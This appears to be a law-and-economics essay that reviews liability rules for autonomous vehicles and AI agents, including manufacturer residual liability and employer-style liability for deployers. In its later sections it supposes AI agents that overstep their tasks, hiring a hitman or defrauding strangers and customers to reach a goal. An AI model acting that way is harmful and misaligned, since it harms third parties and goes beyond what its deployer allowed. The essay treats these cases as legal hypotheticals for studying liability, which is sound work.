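When most cars drive themselves, many accidents will involve two robots, and each owner will be both an injurer and a victim. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) argues that ordinary strict liability would then achieve nothing. Suppose two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. If each must compensate the other, each still ends up $25,000 worse off, as if there were no liability. Because each owner bears only half of the crash's $50,000 cost to society, both drive too much and demand too little safety.

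Strict manufacturer liability leads to the same result in his model. Each manufacturer pays $25,000 to the other car's owner and recovers it through a mileage fee. The owners receive compensation for their own losses but pay these fees, so a crash again costs each of them $25,000.

Shavell proposes that damages go to the state. Each owner would then bear his own $25,000 loss and also pay $25,000 for the other owner's, either directly or through the manufacturer's mileage fee. Because he would face the full $50,000, he would choose the right mileage and level of safety. Victims would rely on their own insurance, which Shavell considers a cheaper way to compensate people than lawsuits. The journal version, Shavell (2020), makes the same proposal.

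His argument exposes a weakness in MRL. If both owners were careful, a usage fee that covers the manufacturer's liability reflects only half the cost of the crash. The victim's activity is again the problem, but here the victim is another driver, who could easily drive less.

But Shavell's claim that manufacturer liability changes nothing depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is. Without manufacturer liability, buyers bear their own losses and so will pay for safer cars. If they cannot judge safety, as Guerra and colleagues assume, manufacturers are not under pressure from buyers to make cars safer. Making manufacturers liable for the other car's losses would then give them half of the right incentive instead of none.

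Guerra and colleagues object that victims would have no reason to sue under Shavell's rule because they would receive no damages. Shavell accepts that the two owners in his example could save $50,000 between them by hiding the crash. He expects the cars' electronic records to reveal the crash, and would have the state require reports from the systems that keep those records.

Shavell is less sure about applying his rule to other kinds of accident, which people could conceal more easily. Where injurers and victims are separate groups, he thinks strict liability with a contributory negligence defence may work tolerably well. MRL is meant for accidents of this kind, such as a robot injuring a bystander, so Shavell's rule is a serious rival mainly for collisions between robots.

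### Judging the design instead of the driving

In *Automatorts*, an unfinished discussion draft, Talley (2019) proposes adapting negligence law instead. He models roads that human drivers share with self-driving cars. In his model, a self-driving car avoids every kind of accident its designers anticipated and does nothing useful in any other situation. Talley would have courts ask whether the designers prepared the car for enough situations, because it makes no sense to ask whether such a car took due care at the moment of the crash.

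Ordinary damages may be so low that a designer would rather pay them than meet the standard. They cover only injuries, while a better design also saves pedestrians the effort of protecting themselves. Talley would increase the award to make up the difference. Suppose a pedestrian takes $1 worth of extra care in each encounter that the car cannot handle, and one such encounter in 1,000 still ends in an accident. The court would add $1,000 to the damages for each accident. With this correction, negligence and strict liability with a contributory negligence defence can both lead to efficient choices in his model.

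Guerra and colleagues reply that MRL is simpler and more practical than Talley's rule. Under his rule, courts would have to decide how many situations a good design should cover, and the manufacturer has most of the information they would need. His draft also treats the car's designer and user as one party and leaves activity levels for later, so it does not address overuse.

Talley raises a difficulty with strict liability that applies to MRL too. Suppose a careful human driver causes $300 of expected accident losses a year, and a self-driving car would cause $100. Under a negligence rule, the driver pays nothing for those losses, but the price of the self-driving car includes its $100. People who value the time and attention they would save at less than the extra cost would therefore keep driving, even though switching would make the roads safer. Guerra and colleagues' model does not capture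 this effect because it leaves out the option of doing the same job without a robot. Holding human drivers strictly liable as well would remove the distortion, but that would be a much larger reform.

A reviewer of Guerra and colleagues' paper suggested reversing MRL, so that the operator is strictly liable unless the manufacturer was negligent. Guerra and colleagues answer that the manufacturer would then do too little research, because it would not receive the full benefit of preventing accidents.

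### Beyond robots

The owner of a swimming pool already has to repair a faulty diving board or clear a blocked exit. Under Parisi's extension of MRL, the owner would also pay if two careful swimmers collided because of something about the pool. The owner would then have a reason to make safety improvements that no court would have required. Similarly, a toll road company would have a reason to install better lighting.

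When more than one third party controls a risk, it is harder to say who should pay. If a self-driving car crashes on a dark toll road, the manufacturer might have prevented it with better software, or the road company with better lighting. Parisi's model has only one third party. He concedes that who should bear the residual loss is an empirical question, which depends on whose precautions reduce the risk of accidents most cost-effectively.

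## What the analysis implies for companies that deploy AI agents

Many firms now use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers or paying invoices with little supervision. The firm that uses an agent, its deployer, often builds it on a model trained by another company, the developer. One proposal would make deployers liable for their agents as employers are liable for their employees. Guerra and colleagues do not discuss this proposal. Their reasoning extends to it if we treat the deployer as the operator and the developer as the manufacturer, but they did not make this extension or derive its results.

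### Why employers pay for their employees

An employer is liable for a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue) that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Courts read "in the course of the job" broadly. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, gives the example of *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunk Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The court held the government liable because an enterprise that employs seamen who cross drydocks drunk can expect this kind of damage. It would have decided otherwise if he had broken something in the street on his way to the ship.

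The economic case for holding employers liable for their employees' negligence is that employees often can't pay for the harm they cause. A delivery driver who causes a $500,000 injury cannot pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make him careful. If his employer owed nothing either, it could ignore the injuries its drivers caused. Liability gives the employer a reason to train and check its drivers, and to send out fewer vans when the deliveries aren't worth their full cost, including injuries. The incentive to send out fewer vans is incomplete, because the employer still owes nothing for accidents that happen when the driver is careful.

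An AI agent has no money and no fear of being sued, so the first part of this argument fully applies to it. The rest fits less well. A deployer can choose the agent's tasks, its permissions (whether it may spend money, for example) and how closely to watch it, but usually can't change how the underlying model makes decisions. An employer who has paid a victim also typically has a right to recover the money from the employee, whereas a deployer could only seek it from the developer.

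### What a careful deployer would owe

Under manufacturer residual liability (MRL), a deployer pays if it was negligent, for example by letting an agent meant for drafting emails issue refunds without any limit, or by ignoring the agent's alerts. If the deployer was careful, the developer pays.

Employer-style liability would make a careful deployer pay too, provided that the agent committed something like a tort. Huberman would judge this by the machine's outward behaviour, asking whether it fell short of what the law expects of a reasonable person. The two rules then divide the loss as follows when the victim was careful:

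| Deployer | Agent's conduct, judged as a person's | MRL | Employer-style liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Careless or reasonable | Deployer | Deployer |
| Careful | Careless | Developer | Deployer |
| Careful | Reasonable | Developer | Victim |

If a self-driving car skids on an unusually slippery road where a good human driver would have skidded too, its conduct is not a tort under Huberman's test. The victim bears the loss, as she did under the law of 2021. Employer-style liability therefore gives nobody a reason to prevent accidents that a careful person would also have had, although better software might prevent many of them.

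### Who can observe and price the other's contribution

A stricter version would make the operator pay for every accident, however careful he was and however safe his robot was. In the running example, he would take the right care with the robot he has and stop using it once another use was worth less than its full cost. But he does not control research, and if buyers cannot judge safety, no manufacturer gains by spending more than the required $50 on it. Each use then costs the operator $4 in care and $4 in expected damages, so he uses the robot 50 times and the surplus is $50.

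If operators can judge how safe a robot is, they will pay for safety. After subtracting spending on care and damages, a robot with $50 of research is worth $100 to the operator, and one with $200 of research is worth $400. The extra $150 of research raises what the operator would pay by $300, so competing manufacturers provide it, and the surplus after research spending reaches $200.

| Who bears the residual loss | Care per use | Uses | Research | Surplus |
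|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who cannot judge safety | $4 | 50 | $50 | $50 |
| Operator who can judge safety | $2 | 100 | $200 | $200 |
| Manufacturer charging a flat price | $2 | 125 | $224 | $178 |
| Manufacturer charging a fee per use as well | $2 | 100 | $200 | $200 |

Either the manufacturer or the operator can bear the loss if it can observe and price what the other contributes. Guerra and colleagues prefer the manufacturer because the operator's use of a robot is easier to measure than the robot's quality. They mention that manufacturers could sell safety upgrades to liable operators, but operators would have to be able to tell which upgrades were good.

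The example favours manufacturer liability partly because the required minimum of research is so low. If regulators required $150 of research instead of $50, strict operator liability would produce a surplus of about $191 even with ignorant buyers, which is more than manufacturer liability achieves with a flat price. Good safety regulation of manufacturers thus weakens the case for making them bear the residual loss.

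The risk of using an AI agent is also harder to measure than the risk of driving a car, for which miles driven are a fair measure. Developers can count the tokens an agent uses, but an agent may use as many tokens to summarise a memo as to transfer a company's savings. A deployer paying per token would pay the same for both, so the fee would give it no reason to keep the agent away from the bank account. A developer could charge more for risky permissions, though it would have to know a good deal about each customer's business. Some deployers, such as banks, can test models and negotiate over their safety, much as airlines can with autopilots, but small shops cannot. Even a bank will struggle to detect failures that occur once in a million tasks.

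### Safety spending in an AI supply chain

In Tsoy's main model, the firms that buy access from an AI provider bear the accident costs, as they would under strict deployer liability. The provider first invests in safety training. The firms then bargain with it over access fees, add their own safety training and decide how much to produce. The provider's training helps every firm, whereas training added by a firm helps only that firm but is better suited to its tasks.

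The firms in this model know how safe the provider's AI is, and they pay more for a safer one. Even so, the provider may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its investment creates for them. For example, suppose the provider charges flat subscriptions and has the same bargaining power as each firm, and that quadrupling its training data doubles the benefit to a firm. If the firms also train the AI themselves, Tsoy's formulas put the provider's safety data at a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. The running example avoids this underinvestment because its manufacturers compete and sell to identical buyers.

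In this case the agents end up no less safe, because each firm's own training makes up exactly for what the provider left undone. The waste is that many firms pay separately for work the provider could have done once. But Tsoy's firms can retrain the model, which the operators in the robot papers cannot do. A deployer that can only write instructions for someone else's model is more like those operators, so if the provider did too little, the deployer's customers would get a less safe agent.

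When deployers bear the accident costs, the choice of fee also involves a trade-off between restraining use and rewarding the provider's investment in safety. Per-token fees restrain use, but they leave a smaller gain for the provider to share, so Tsoy finds that the provider invests more in safety when it charges subscriptions.

In an appendix, Tsoy also makes the provider liable. If the law only shifts some of the firms' existing accident costs to the provider, nobody's profits or safety spending change, because the provider recovers the money through higher access fees. Guerra and colleagues mention a similar "irrelevance result" in the economics of product liability, which holds that output is efficient whoever is liable, as long as consumers perceive the risk correctly.

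The choice between deployer and developer can still matter, because the appendix assumes that the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee. Each can therefore see and pay for what the other does. Small deployers that accept a developer's standard terms do no such bargaining. The result also concerns only costs that already fall on someone in the supply chain. In Tsoy's model, making the chain pay for losses that strangers used to bear usually increases safety spending, unless most of the new costs come from accidents that no amount of training would prevent. In that case, the liability mainly shrinks the market.

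Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, whose frequency falls predictably with more training data. The model does not cover catastrophes. A developer cannot use access fees to recover a loss larger than its whole business, and a deployer would be even less able to pay for one.

A developer also cannot charge for risk when it lets anyone download its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, free of charge. It cannot see how people use the model and cannot update their copies. MRL would still make the developer pay for the residual loss, so it might well stop publishing weights. The case for making deployers bear that loss is therefore stronger for these models than for models that developers run on their own servers.

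### The case for deployer liability

Huberman argues mainly from fairness. Someone who drives carelessly and hurts a pedestrian has to pay, but someone who deploys a machine that drives just as badly may owe nothing if he had no reason to expect it to, even though he uses the machine's independence for his own ends. Huberman would close this gap without making machines legal persons. He calls them "pure legal agents", which have no rights or duties of their own but whose acts can make a deployer liable.

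Another, more practical argument is that a customer whose money disappears knows which shop she dealt with but may not know whose model the shop's agent runs on.

Deployers also have much control over the harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI agent to read scans. The doctor could prevent new errors by checking every scan himself, but he would then gain little from the agent. The harm a mediocre tool does depends on how much he relies on it.

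However, this kind of control mostly supports a negligence rule. A court can check what permissions a firm gave its agent and whether anyone reviewed the results, so the threat of being found negligent should be enough to make the firm careful. By Shavell's reasoning, residual liability is needed for precautions that courts cannot check. For deployers, the main such precaution is limiting the number of tasks they delegate. Strict deployer liability would discourage them from delegating tasks that are barely worth delegating, but so would a well-designed usage fee.

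Huberman also leaves open who counts as the deployer. It could be the user, because the agent pursues the user's goals, or the manufacturer or another distributor, because the agent's designers built in its behavior. He would let policy decide, including the efficient allocation of accident costs. The robot papers offer an answer on how to allocate those costs, and if courts followed it, his version of vicarious liability would often fall on the developer, as MRL does.

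### The missing standard for an agent's negligence

Guerra and colleagues hold that a robot cannot be negligent. If they are right, employer-style liability for AI agents lacks its first requirement, a tort committed by the employee. Ramakrishnan (2026) develops this objection in detail in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He applies it mainly to vicarious liability for developers, but deployers raise the same problem.

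He sees little difficulty with intentional wrongs. If an AI agent hires a hitman in pursuit of a goal, a court can treat that as intentional without deciding whether the agent is conscious. Carelessness is harder to judge, because a model may produce a wrong diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could call unreasonable. The court could instead compare the model's error rate with that of human doctors, but once most doctors rely on the same model, its own errors become the standard. If a general-purpose assistant runs a house and burns it down, there is no obvious group of humans to compare it with. A court that compared it with other AI systems would have to choose which ones, and they differ in design, computing power and surrounding software.

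These difficulties seem serious for general-purpose agents, but less so for self-driving cars, because courts have long experience of what a careful driver does. MRL avoids them because a court doesn't have to decide whether the agent behaved reasonably, only whether the agent's decision caused the harm and whether the people involved were careful.

Employers are liable only for what employees do in the course of the job, and this limit is also a problem when the rule is applied to AI agents. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is told to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange along the way. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employer isn't liable for an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve the employer. Huberman would ask whether the harm is a characteristic risk of the task, a test that covers many acts the deployer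 never authorised. But he thinks that if a self-driving car runs its engine in a garage to recharge its battery and kills a passenger with carbon monoxide, the death may fall outside the risks of driving. This kind of strange behaviour is what worries people about AI agents, and a rule that excuses the deployer because the behaviour was strange would leave some of the worst accidents uncovered.

Ramakrishnan concedes one significant advantage to vicarious liability. Suppose an agent assigned to keep an online business profitable defrauds someone to do it. Negligence law generally gives the victim no claim against a developer that carelessly released the agent, because it imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Fraud is a tort in its own right, so treating the agent like an employee would give the victim a claim. This difference matters a good deal for office agents,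 which are more likely to lose people's money than to injure them. The MRL model takes the loss L as given and has no criteria for which kinds of loss count, so a legislature adopting the rule would have to decide.

Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence law. If a model did something closely analogous to an intentional tort or crime, the victim could take her case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. For him the central question is whether the developer behaved reasonably, which Guerra and colleagues doubt a court can answer, at least when it concerns how much research was enough. Ramakrishnan's proposal would help victims of an agent that commits fraud, but it would do less for a victim of an ordinary mistake that more research might have prevented.

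### Claims against both firms

Herbosch reaches a position close to MRL by a different route. He thinks people who never chose to deal with an AI agent should have claims against both its developer and its deployer. He would generally hold developers strictly liable, but not deployers, because a good rule for deployers has to account for how much they could know. The better a deployer understands the agent's limits, the more care the law should require of it, and in simple cases the standard comes close to strict liability.

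Herbosch would do this by refining existing law. American courts already apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked, but judge designs by whether they were reasonable. He proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Where AI systems benefit society widely, he would use insurance schemes or subsidies to relieve developers of some of the cost.

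His rule gives developers a good reason to explain their products. It may also tempt them to warn deployers about everything and then blame them for knowing the risks, much as a manufacturer under MRL could write an unrealistic manual. Herbosch recognizes the danger of rewarding designs that draw attention to the deployer's negligence instead of preventing harm. He doubts that a deployer's carelessness should free the developer from liability, since American law can treat enabling someone else's negligence as negligence. Under MRL, the deployer's negligence does free the developer, unless the victim can prove a defect under ordinary product liability law.

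The law could give the victim someone to sue and still preserve the developer's incentives by letting her collect from the deployer and letting a careful deployer recover the whole amount from the developer. A negligent deployer would recover nothing. The final burden would then fall as it does under manufacturer residual liability (MRL), apart from the cost of a second claim and the risk that the developer cannot pay. Guerra and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for malfunctions, in which operators who have to pay under conventional law then sue the manufacturer.

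This right of recourse depends on the contract between the two firms. If developers could exclude it in their standard terms, careful deployers would bear the residual loss. In the running example with buyers who cannot judge safety, the surplus would then be $50 instead of $178 or $200. A law that relied on recourse would probably have to limit such exclusions, at least in contracts with small deployers.

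Proving negligence would also work differently for AI agents. A robot's manufacturer can build in a log, but an AI agent often works inside the deployer's own systems, so the deployer may hold the records of what it told the agent to do and who checked the results. The law would therefore need to require deployers to keep those records, and courts would need to presume negligence if a deployer failed to produce them.

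One company may train a model, a second may build a customer-service agent on it, and a shop may use the agent. Guerra and colleagues don't address how firms on the manufacturer's side, here the first two companies, should divide liability. For AI agents, that division could matter as much as the one between manufacturer and operator, because the second company often writes the agent's instructions and connects it to other software.

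A company that trains a model and also runs agents on it is both manufacturer and operator. Under MRL it would pay for every accident that the agents' decisions caused, unless the victim was careless. It would choose its research, care and use together, which in the running example leads to the optimum without any fee. Ordinary product liability may not apply to this company. As Ramakrishnan points out, it covers only products that a firm has sold or distributed commercially, and a developer that keeps a model for its own use may never do either.
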